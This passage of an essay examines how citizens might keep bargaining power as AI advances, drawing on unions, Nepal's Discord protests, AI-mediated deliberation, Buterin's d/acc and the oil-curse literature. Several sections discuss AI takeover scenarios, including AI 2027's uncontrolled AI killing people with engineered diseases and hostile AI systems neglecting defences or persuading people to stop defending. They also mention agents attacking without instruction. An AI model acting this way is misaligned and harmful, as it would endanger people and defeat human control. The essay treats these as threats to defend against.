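Open-weight models are another protection, since no developer can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. Their value depends partly on how far they lag behind the best commercial models. For checking a bill against a contract, a one-year lag is only a delay, because once an open-weight model can do the job reliably, a better model adds little. In a contest, the same lag can matter every year, because the opponent's agent keeps improving too. It also matters more when models are improving quickly. The customer with the $400 claim could probably use an older model to find the overcharge, but might need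 a newer one to out-argue the company.

People could benefit from open-weight models without running one themselves. A charity or small firm could use one to offer a rival agent, which would make it riskier for commercial providers to exploit their users. But a phone company, for example, could still block that agent from its website.

### Something to bargain with

Easier bargaining makes existing rights more useful, but people still need rights or money to bargain with. In Krier's example of the diesel truck, the family receives a fee because it has a right to clean air. If the trucking company had a right to pollute, the family would have to pay the company to stay away. Krier acknowledges that these starting rights determine who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs cash. If AI took away most people's wages, as Kulveit and colleagues fear,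 many more people would be in the farmer's position. Krier would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments, which would help people who have little to spend.

Deals with the government are harder to enforce. A court can make a trucking company pay what it promised, but no outside body can force a government to keep its word. Krier admits this and suggests using AI to audit spending, detect corruption and publish what officials do. These tools would make it harder for a government to break its promises unnoticed. But the government would have to install them and act on the results, and it would have less reason to do either once it no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

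## AI in unions, protests and public deliberation

AI agents may help one customer recover money from a phone company, but people have to organise to win a higher minimum wage or a new government. Organising takes time and sometimes courage, and AI can save much of the time.

### The collective action problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act even when every member would gain. A member benefits from the group's success whether or not she helped, so she would rather leave the work to others.

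Suppose 1,000 warehouse workers want a raise worth $2,000 a year to each of them, and each extra active member makes success 0.1 percentage points more likely. A worker who joins adds $2,000 to the group's expected gains but only $2 to her own. If her share of the organising takes ten hours, which she values at $200, she won't join. AI could identify her colleagues' shared complaints, draft and translate the leaflets, and plan the meetings. If that cuts her share to three minutes, worth $1, her expected gain from joining is slightly more than the value of her time.

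Suppose active members also run a 1% risk of dismissal, which would cost her $10,000. That adds $100 to her expected costs, which a better leaflet doesn't change. AI also can't give up wages in her place during a strike or make her trust colleagues she has never met.

The risk of being fired for organising a strike falls as more workers join, because an employer can fire five people much more easily than 600. Software could collect secret pledges to strike and reveal them only once 600 people had signed, so that nobody had to go first. The workers would have to trust whoever kept the list, and some might still back out on the day.

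Olson thought large groups usually needed compulsion or members-only benefits to get people to contribute. Unions have long offered such benefits, including legal help and insurance. Personal AI advisers could undermine these benefits, because a worker who can ask a chatbot to explain her contract for free has one less reason to pay union dues.

### What unions do with AI

There is little evidence on how unions use AI to organise. LRI Online's *How Labor Unions Are Leveraging AI*, a post by a consultancy, describes chatbots that answer workers' questions and recruit members. The Service Employees International Union, a large American union, is developing one with The Workers Lab to make contracts easier to understand. The post also describes unions using data analysis to find workers who already seem inclined to organise. It is a weak source, and it describes these tools without showing whether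 they have helped a union win anything.

Unions have tried more visibly to influence how employers use AI. In *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, Mills Rodrigo (2025) found that American unions mostly accept that the technology could raise productivity but want workers involved in decisions about it. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and an officer of a local teachers' union, says in an interview carried by The Real News Network that his national union has focused too much on helping teachers adapt to AI and too little on building their power in school districts.

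AI is also giving some people a new reason to organise. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) quotes a software engineer and union member who describes a "large groundswell" of organising among technology workers, after they realised that even good engineers can lose their jobs. High pay had made many of them feel safe without a union. But they are organising because they have become easier to replace, so their unions could gain members but have less leverage when they strike.

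### Nepal's uprising on Discord

In September 2025, young Nepalis organised a revolt on Discord, a chat platform. Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State* reconstructs it from the group's message log. The government had blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September. Three nights later, with 217 people online, members of a new Discord server wrote a plan assigning roles to medics, legal contacts and other volunteers. One member built a protest website in under two hours.

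The next day police fired on the protesters, and 19 young people died. Members had advised students to wear school uniform so that they would be harder to portray as agitators, and many of the dead and injured were wearing it. Thousands of people then joined the server every hour, although Olson's reasoning suggests that the shootings should have kept them at home. Anger and solidarity can outweigh calculations of personal risk, at least for a few days.

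The moderators could not control a group growing that fast. Members shared the locations of properties linked to politicians, and on 9 September crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and other buildings. The prime minister resigned that day. The army chief then asked the protesters' representatives who should lead the country, and they put the question to a vote on the server, which had grown to 160,000 members. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won 3,833 of the 7,713 votes, just under half. Nepal's president appointed her interim prime minister within days, and OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025) notes that her supporters had cited her record of taking on corruption.

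AI had a small part in this. According to The Times' *Nepali protesters use ChatGPT to pick their new leader*, members of the server asked ChatGPT for possible candidates and for the arguments for and against them. One answer favoured Karki as interim leader. Members also debated the candidates themselves and voted, and the report doesn't establish that the chatbot changed anyone's vote, although the headline makes it sound decisive. The practice would matter more in a movement whose members all consulted the same chatbot, because the chatbot's developer could then influence whom they supported.

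The voters made up about 5% of the server's members and 0.04% of Nepal's nearly 19 million registered voters. Half of Nepal's population has no internet access. Members used pseudonyms, so it is hard to know how many voters were Nepali citizens. The legal writer Gupta (2025) objects in *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost* that a people should exercise its sovereignty through its constitution, not through a digital poll.

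An election in March 2026 partly answered that objection. The party the movement had aligned itself with won a majority, and Balen Shah, the mayor of Kathmandu and the protesters' favourite, became prime minister. In Bangladesh, where a student movement brought down the government in 2024, the party that young protesters founded won only six of 300 seats. Shaswot Lamichhane, one of the Discord moderators, calls Nepal an exception and says nearly all protests fail.

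### The Habermas Machine

Nepal's protesters could assemble a huge group in days, but members of a crowded chat can't easily work out what they agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system designed for that task. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

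The system works with small groups, usually of five. Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election. The group then ranks the most promising drafts and writes criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these criticisms to write revised statements for another vote. One question takes about 15 minutes.

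The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what the group thought.

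The process also changed people's views. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Statements by human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when the group preferred them to the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The machine takes seconds, though, while human mediators needed several minutes.

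The statements represented minority views fairly well. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, views shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move. The researchers measured views immediately after the sessions, so the shifts may not have lasted.

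The assembly also left out the expert testimony that such events normally include. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system gives participants no information and relies on them already having it. If all five members of a group believe the same false rumour, the system can produce a clear group statement that repeats it.

### Can it work outside the laboratory?

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system could in principle mediate among very large groups, although the experiments tested only small ones. Several of them also worked on the original study, which no independent team seems to have repeated. They note that designers could change the rule for counting the simulated votes, for example to give minorities more weight. A union leadership or a ministry could also change the rule for its own benefit,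 so members would need to know the rule and be able to check that the system followed it.

Participants' time also limits deliberation in larger groups. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI has sped up the mediator's work but has not reduced the time participants spend reading, writing and returning for further rounds. It explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. However, in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of AI agents agreed more than the people they were imitating. This result may not carry over from a reasoning task to a wage dispute, but a union that relied on such representatives might call a strike that its members had never really agreed to.

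Some people may not want to take part in deliberation run by AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about AI-run deliberation were less willing to join than those who read about a human-led version, and they expected it to be worse. The difference depended on their attitudes to AI, so an AI-run assembly could over-represent people who are enthusiastic about AI.

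AI meant to help people speak up can also fail them. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, an AI system reworded the junior's private objections and posted them under its own name. The juniors contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted the messages as coming from a machine. Junior staff with a grievance against a manager would probably do better if a respected colleague raised it for them.

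*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a system optimised for consensus may hinder people from reasoning for themselves. Tessler and colleagues reply that a good group statement can record lasting disagreement. For people preparing to confront an employer or a government, the danger is that the most widely acceptable demand is also the easiest to grant. The group may drop a demand that matters greatly to a few members.

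### Taiwan's citizens' assembly on online fraud

Taiwan has come closer to connecting AI-assisted deliberation with law. Early in 2024, advertisements were luring people into investment scams with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The government sent text messages about the problem to 200,000 random phone numbers. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the government received 1,760 valid responses, and 447 people joined an online assembly in 44 groups on 23 March. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists stronger self-regulation by large platforms among the options participants discussed.

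Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that AI only facilitated the discussions and that participants had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could advance. A language model then combined the groups' ideas into one package. Tang says more than 85% of participants were happy with the package and nobody was very unhappy.

Parliament passed new anti-fraud laws that July, and Tang presents this as a result of the assembly. The assembly may have helped, but an article in Taipei Times (2024) links the laws to widespread public dissatisfaction over fraud, which gave politicians another good reason to act. It also says the laws passed without much debate. The assembly's influence would be easier to judge if it had recommended something that a powerful domestic industry opposed. Tang also cites official sources for a fall of more than 94% in deepfake investment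 scams during 2025, but that figure reflects the whole campaign against fraud, not just the effect of consulting citizens.

Tang describes the participants as statistically the same as the wider population. But fewer than 1% of the numbers contacted produced a valid response, and digital practitioners made up 12 of the 44 groups. Organisers can balance a sample by age and region, but people who care about online fraud will still be more likely to answer.

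The ministry also decided what to ask the 2024 assembly. *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* describes earlier workshops held by the ministry, where participants thought it critical whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI frees up. The assembly instead discussed false information and fraud. Those problems were urgent, but citizens who want to bargain over the gains from AI need a way to put that question on the agenda themselves.

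*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne's response to Drago and Laine, proposes permanent assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to oversee advanced AI. His main precedent is France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020, in which 150 people met over seven long weekends and wrote 149 proposals. Vergne says the government has implemented more than 60% of them, but in 2021 the members gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. An assembly that can only make recommendations depends on politicians to act on them.

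### Surveillance and fake participants

Software that helps a union find workers who are ready to organise can also help an employer find them. Employers usually have better data, since they may be able to read work email and see who talks to whom. They were using data to predict union activity before modern chatbots existed. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its stores by their risk of unionising, using factors such as racial diversity and distance from the nearest union.

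In the invented warehouse, AI saved each worker $199 worth of time. If better monitoring raised a worker's risk of dismissal from 1% to 5%, it would add $400 to her expected costs, about twice what she had saved. Laws against firing organisers help, but an employer who learns of a campaign early can still legally respond, for example by raising pay at one site before the campaign spreads. Workers who use a company chatbot to plan may also leave the company a record. Weykamp (2026) reports in *Punching In* that leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, want laws against intrusive monitoring, taking workers' data without consent, and firing people by app.

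States can watch their citizens in the same way. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers for a population of 16 million. AI systems that read messages and recognise faces could let a government watch as many people with a much smaller staff. The Nepali server's log, which includes the time of every message, is still available. Its users' pseudonyms offer limited protection, because people often reveal who they are by mentioning their school or street.

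Quiet filtering may be more effective than open censorship. Nepal's ban on social media angered people, and one provider of software for evading such blocks saw an 8,000% increase in new users. TikTok had complied with the government's registration rules and stayed online. According to Green European Journal, live broadcasts and videos of the protest disappeared from TikTok during the shootings. The magazine also reports that TikTok's automated systems removed 2.82 million videos in Nepal that quarter, but this total doesn't separate protest footage from ordinary rule-breaking.

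In public consultations, a few people can pretend to be millions. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, including 7.7 million that one student had submitted with automated software. Language models make fake comments harder to spot because each one can have a different argument and style. Officials may respond by ignoring the number of comments, which would reduce the influence of genuine campaigns too.

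Taiwan's method offers some protection because the government contacts people at random, which makes it hard for a lobby to bring in fake citizens. Protest movements can't choose their members that way. They could demand proof of identity, but a hostile government would want the resulting list. Nepal's organisers allowed anonymity, and they could not keep out troublemakers or verify their suspicion that political parties had infiltrated the march.

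### What an organised group can still withhold

Easier organising may not help people who have nothing to withhold. Aaron Novik, an organiser with a union at Amazon, said in The Star's *US labour unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025) that workers' ability to withhold their labour is "one of our only tools". The dockworkers could close ports, but if Amazon could run its warehouses without people, even a united workforce could strike for months without stopping deliveries.

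Customers can boycott a company whether or not they have jobs. Suppose a supermarket chain sells goods worth 100 million a month, pays 75 million for them and has 22 million in fixed costs, leaving a profit of 3 million. If a tenth of its customers go elsewhere, profit falls to 0.5 million. Personal AI agents could make boycotts easier by finding each customer another shop. Boycotts still require people to have money to spend, and they work poorly against a company that sells computing power to other businesses.

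Legal action doesn't depend on people having jobs either, and groups can share its cost. But it gives citizens leverage only if courts remain open to them and governments obey the rulings.

Votes are the strongest reason to think citizens could keep leverage, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. If one candidate leads by 2,000 votes, 1,001 of that candidate's supporters can reverse the result by switching to the runner-up, and AI could help them find one another and agree on a demand. Their opponents can use the same tools, and AI has already proved better than professional canvassers at raising donations. Still, politicians who expect a close election have good reason to listen to an organised group of voters.

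A government that no longer needs its citizens might cancel an election or ignore the result. People would then have to rely on disruption, and on officials and soldiers who refuse to help suppress them. Nepal's protesters got an interim leader and then an election after the army chose to negotiate with them. It is hard to know how much the soldiers' sympathies influenced that choice. Protesters facing an automated army could organise as quickly as Nepal's did, but would have no soldiers to win over.

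## Defensive and decentralised technology

Citizens who can't win over an automated army may keep some leverage if they are hard to attack, spy on or cut off from supplies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to concentrate on technology that has this effect. He calls his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, so Buterin disagrees both with people who want to slow technology down and with people who want to speed up all of it.

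### Mountains and castles

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) names four classes of defence. Large-scale physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a war, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine online. Biological defence includes air filters, early detection of new diseases, and vaccines that people can make locally. Cyber defence deals with people who everyone agrees are attackers, such as a thief who breaks into an account. Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who is in the wrong, such as misleading posts. One of Buterin's examples is Community Notes, which displays users' corrections on the social network X when people with different politics approve of them.

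Buterin thinks easy defence helps small groups stay free. He argues that Switzerland could survive while leaving much of its power to its cantons and deciding major questions by referendum partly because of its mountains. Mountains also sheltered the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Asia. Defence can also reduce the demand for coercion at home. For example, a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to punish people who spread a disease. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, adds that where attacking is easy, people risk either a catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control.

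Other historical examples fit the idea less well. Castles are defensive, but they helped lords rule the peasants outside them. Buterin mentions castles as the kind of defence he doesn't want. In Drago and Laine's account, iron weapons broke the power of the charioteers because so many people could afford them, even though iron was as useful for attack as for defence. Whether a technology is cheap and widespread may matter more for citizen leverage than whether it is defensive.

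### Who finds the flaw first?

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attacking with the cost of preventing the attack or limiting the damage. If a $100 attack forces each target to spend $10,000 on protection, the balance favours offence.

AI that finds software flaws could give the advantage to either intruders or developers, because both can use it. An intruder can act after finding a single flaw. A developer has to confirm each flaw, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and get users to install it, but one repair can protect millions of people.

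Suppose a developer gets such a tool 90 days before intruders do, and publishes its repairs on day 30. An online service can install them the same day. Hospitals that use the software install updates every 180 days, on different dates. When the intruders get the tool on day 90, two thirds of the hospitals are still exposed, and the last one stays exposed until day 210. The hospitals would all have the repairs in time if the head start lasted 120 days longer, or if they installed updates every 60 days, which wouldn't require keeping the tool from anyone for longer.

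Drago and Laine worry most about old code maintained by organisations with little technical skill, especially code that controls physical infrastructure. They suggest using AI to rewrite it from scratch. That would help a hospital only if somebody also installed the new version and trained the staff.

Buterin expects software security to favour defence in the end. He argues that developers will run the best flaw-finding tools before they release a program, so intruders with equally good tools will find little that the developers missed. AI could also make formal verification easier, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, although the specification itself can be wrong. Buterin supports his forecast with a falling trend in the number of flaws per thousand lines of code, but the figures are weak evidence because they come from a survey by an AI research tool.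 He also concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent flaw-finding tool would find many flaws.

### Restricted access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

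Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute help explain the caution. In May 2026 the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that progress on its cyber tasks had been faster than the earlier trend. Vetting users can't remove all the danger, because a trustworthy user's agent might attack someone without being told to.

Small organisations can defend themselves if everyone can use such models, but criminals can also attack them more easily. If only selected organisations have access, the company that chooses them gains power over everyone else's security. A hospital without access still benefits when a large vendor repairs the software the hospital uses, but a charity or newspaper that runs its own software may get no help. A government with access could learn about flaws before vendors repair them and use them to spy on its opponents.

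Restricting access for a fixed period would reduce these problems, as would publishing the criteria for choosing defenders and requiring them to report the flaws they find. The restriction can't last forever, because open-weight models will probably reach the same capability later. A short head start is much more useful if someone uses it to help hospitals and charities install fixes.

Buterin distrusts plans that rely on a trustworthy central authority, because that authority can itself be the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air. In nine small polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred to delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone rather than let one group have it first, whichever company, government or international body he named. His followers are not a representative sample.

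If the danger became acute, he would rather restrict everybody equally. He proposes that industrial AI chips should run only if three international bodies sign an approval every week. Withholding the approval could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Exempting armies would be hard because each approval would cover all the chips at once. Yet any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI by refusing to sign, and giving them that much central power conflicts with his programme's aim of decentralisation.

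### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine include defensive technology in a broader programme against the intelligence curse. They expect that after a catastrophe involving AI, frightened citizens would accept emergency powers that governments rarely give back. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical in which everyone has to wear cameras and microphones that AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. Defensive technology would make such measures harder to justify.

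Their first step is therefore to avert catastrophes. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would check their customers and orders, public health agencies would look for new diseases in wastewater, and building owners would clean indoor air with ultraviolet light. Governments would fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. Checks on DNA customers also centralise some control, but they affect far fewer people than camera surveillance of everyone would.

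The second step is to diffuse AI so that people stay economically useful for as long as possible. Drago and Laine want tools that rely on a person's judgement, and models that small businesses can adapt to their local knowledge. They also want AI to be cheap. If a system that does a skilled worker's job costs $20,000 a year, an employer can afford to replace her with it, but she may not be able to afford it to start a rival business.

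Drago and Laine concede that such tools won't keep people competitive forever and may widen inequality by helping the most talented workers most. They hope that everyone will later have an agent that earns income by drawing on its user's taste and judgement. This would work only for people whose judgement still added value. They would also bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that people keep legal control even after they stop doing most of the work.

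The third step is to democratise institutions. AI could show politicians what voters want in much more detail than opinion polls do, and help citizens trace which companies lobbied for a law. Drago and Laine also want campaign finance reform, tougher anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures that can keep up with a government that uses AI. Politicians would have to pass most of these reforms while they still depend on citizens' work, and some politicians benefit from the present rules.

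The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technology, has separated two ideas that Buterin combines. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces two scenarios that run to 2035. Petrini and Erkers wrote them as starting points for criticism and do not predict or endorse either one. In the first, developers build "tool AI", which the Foresight Institute describes as powerful but controllable. According to a Future of Life Institute podcast about the project, this path prioritises human oversight and democratic control. The second follows d/acc and relies on decentralised development of defensive technology. Contributors to this second scenario included people from the vaccine developer PopVax, the forecasting site Metaculus and Gitcoin, which funds shared software.

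Tool AI needs institutions that can stop developers from building more autonomous systems. Decentralisation makes that harder, because a regulator can inspect five companies more easily than 5,000 independent developers. Buterin hopes legal liability could help, because users who had to pay for damage their AI caused would prefer systems that keep them in control, which would give developers a reason to build those. But users may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a disaster, so he would also consider making developers and companies that offer AI services liable.

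### Can defence stay ahead?

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system that nobody controls kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objected in July 2025 that the scenario gives its leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Since people in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, he thinks they should also have much better protection against disease.

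He illustrates this with a rough calculation. Better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so each case would lead to at most one more. But if only half of transmission happened in buildings with better air, that measure would cut the spread by a factor of only 1.6, and all three together by about seven, so measles could still spread. The warnings also work only if people can afford to stay at home, so sick pay would be part of the defence.

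Buterin argues that a serious chance of failure might deter an AI system from attacking at all, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily. His argument requires that local authorities keep control of their own defences, and that the attacker can neither hack all of those defences at once nor persuade everyone to stop defending themselves. To counter persuasion, he proposes that individuals run their own AI advisers, which could warn them about manipulation even if the manipulator were somewhat more capable.

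In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposts the reply with objections. He expects the leading companies to have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business by then. That would leave only hostile AI systems able to build the defences, and they could fund impressive projects while neglecting any that would stop them. Even a country with unhackable power stations could lose to an army of robots. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson argues that human experts could draw up their own list of the best defences and notice what the AI had left out. He also thinks defenders could survive being six months behind, because an attacker would still need years to build its physical infrastructure.

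Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether several developers will stay close to the frontier and at least one will have AI that people can trust. Kokotajlo accepts that defenders would have a better chance if progress were slower. He also agrees with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if safety depends on a balance of power.

Citizens would face much the same problem if the threat came from a government or company. A protest movement can't rely on security software from a firm that reports to the police. It needs an independent supplier whose product it can check, and someone has to fund that supplier.

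### Who pays for defence?

Clean air in a school protects everyone who enters, and a repair to free software protects everyone who uses it, including people who paid nothing. Individuals therefore have little reason to pay for either, even when everybody would gain. Buterin notes that the leading projects in many fields relevant to d/acc, including vaccines, are proprietary, partly because giving up control makes it harder to earn money. Balvi, a fund that supports open-source defences against airborne disease, got its money from a cryptocurrency windfall, which other defenders can't plan on.

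He has helped develop a method called quadratic funding, which divides a pool of money according to how many people support each project as well as how much they give. In its simplest form, a project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on is due this total:

Funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the project gets only that $100. This keeps rich donors from dominating, but Buterin acknowledges that it can turn into a popularity contest, in which apps that people see attract donations while the obscure software those apps depend on gets little.

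Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models compete to estimate the remaining comparisons, and the jurors' answers determine how much weight each model gets. This may divide the money more sensibly, but somebody still has to provide it.

Liability could get organisations that now neglect security to spend money on it. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment pay if an AI system hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. Hospitals would have a strong reason to install updates every 60 days instead of every 180. A large hospital chain could afford the extra staff needed to do this, but a rural clinic might close. To prevent such closures, the government would have to subsidise small organisations' security or exempt them from liability, and an exemption would leave them vulnerable to attack.

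A government that no longer needed workers would have less reason to protect them, but still some. An epidemic that starts in a poor district can spread to ministers, and intruders can use a poorly secured computer to attack a bank. Rulers might therefore pay to protect the public because doing so also protects them. But they could instead install air filters only in their own buildings and leave everyone else unprotected.

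Even cheap defences don't appear automatically. In a comment on Buterin's reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of caution about AI, asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The example suggests that companies may not build such a defence until somebody demands it or pays for it.

### Safe but no longer needed

People who are safe from hackers and epidemics may still have nothing to offer an employer. In the invented budget where AI does most of the work, a general strike costs the government only 10 million a day, and better protection from attack doesn't change that. For this reason, defence is only the first step in Drago and Laine's programme, which depends on people using the time that safety gives them to secure ownership or stronger political rights.

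Buterin shares the worry that people could be comfortable but powerless, and compares this to living as the pets of superintelligent machines. In the long term, he proposes connecting people's minds more closely to AI, first through better tools and later through brain implants or similar devices, so that people keep taking part in decisions. He wants open-source developers to lead this work because a company that could read its users' thoughts would have immense power over them. Even if the devices worked, someone with a basic model might still have little to offer an employer whose AI was far better.

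Defensive technology helps more directly with sources of leverage other than work. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe and helps them coordinate without taking away their freedom. Workers planning a strike or citizens investigating a minister need this protection whether or not the economy depends on their work.

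Zero-knowledge proofs, which Buterin recommends, could have helped Nepal's protesters, who had no safe way to check who was voting on their server. Such a proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Each voter could use a digital passport to prove that she was a Nepali citizen and was voting only once, without giving her name. The organisers would have no list of members for the police to seize. But the government would still issue the passports, so it could deny them to its opponents or create extra ones to rig the vote.

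## Norway and Alaska: democracies that live partly on oil

Citizens who owned a share of AI companies could have an income even if no employer needed them. But Drago and Laine fear that a government funded by AI profits would neglect its people, as they think many oil states do. Norway and Alaska have relied partly on oil revenue for decades and remain democracies. In Alaska, though, politicians have cut the yearly payment residents had come to expect.

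### Does oil hold back democracy?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those whose fuel exports were large relative to their economies tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of them. They can also afford stronger security forces. Growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy. AI profits could pay for favours and security forces just as well.

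A link between oil and dictatorship doesn't prove that oil causes dictatorship. A dictator may have made his country dependent on oil by ruining its other industries. Lasting differences between countries, such as their history, could also affect both oil dependence and dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies covered too few years and couldn't rule out such causes. They collected data from 1800 to 2006 and examined whether each country became less democratic as its own resource wealth grew. They found no evidence that it did.

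Comparing a country with its own past can miss cases where oil prevented democracy. If a kingdom finds oil and stays a kingdom, its democracy score doesn't change, even if it would have become a democracy without the oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by specifying how countries might otherwise have developed, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

In 2014 Andersen and Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo's analysis does show a negative link between oil and democracy, but only after the 1970s. Many governments nationalised their oil industries in that decade, which let them take the profits. In 2017 Lall supported this reading after correcting for missing data. Authoritarian states are more likely to have gaps in their statistics, so dropping incomplete records leaves a sample with too many democracies.

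If Andersen and Ross are right, oil does the most harm when the government controls the money. This complicates the case for public ownership of AI, because a government that took a large share of AI profits would gain the kind of income that seems to have helped rulers of oil states stay in power. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid that but make their owners more powerful.

The effect also varies widely between countries. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined 29 studies and found a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy worldwide, which differed by region and by the quality of institutions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that the political scientist Thad Dunning found the opposite pattern in Latin America, where oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours and dictatorships with oil were more likely to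 democratise. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimated how individual countries would have developed without a giant oil discovery, and also found that the effect varied. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect on three common measures of democracy and civil rights.

Much of the evidence for a resource curse concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic. Ross concluded in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Drago and Laine's argument depends on a different claim, that established democracies decay once their governments can do without citizens' work. The oil studies offer much less evidence about this. Still, Ahmadov's results suggest that a country's earlier political system matters less than its wider economic and political institutions,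 so a long record of elections may not be enough to protect a democracy.

### How Norway saves and spends its oil money

The Norwegian state earns money from oil by taxing oil companies and by owning stakes in oil fields and in the energy company Equinor. It puts its net income from oil into the Government Pension Fund Global, which it set up in 1990 and which invests abroad. Each year parliament transfers enough from the fund to cover the gap between the government's spending and its non-oil revenue.

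A fiscal rule guides the size of this transfer. As Oil & Gas 360's *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund* (2025) explains, spending from the fund must on average stay within its expected return after inflation. The government can therefore spend more in a recession and less in a boom. According to *The budgetary rule*, a reference article, Norway introduced the rule in 2001 and in 2017 lowered the expected return from 4% to 3%, with the support of every party in parliament but one. The rule is a political agreement that a majority could abandon.

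Norway's central bank manages the investments. The finance ministry sets limits on how it does so and reports on those limits to parliament. For example, the bank may depart only so far from a standard index of shares and bonds. This arrangement makes it harder for a minister to direct the money to a friend's company.

The fund is now worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). It also depends less and less on new oil money. In 2025 the fund earned about 2.4 trillion kroner on its investments, roughly eight times the net inflow from the state (European Pensions, *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*).

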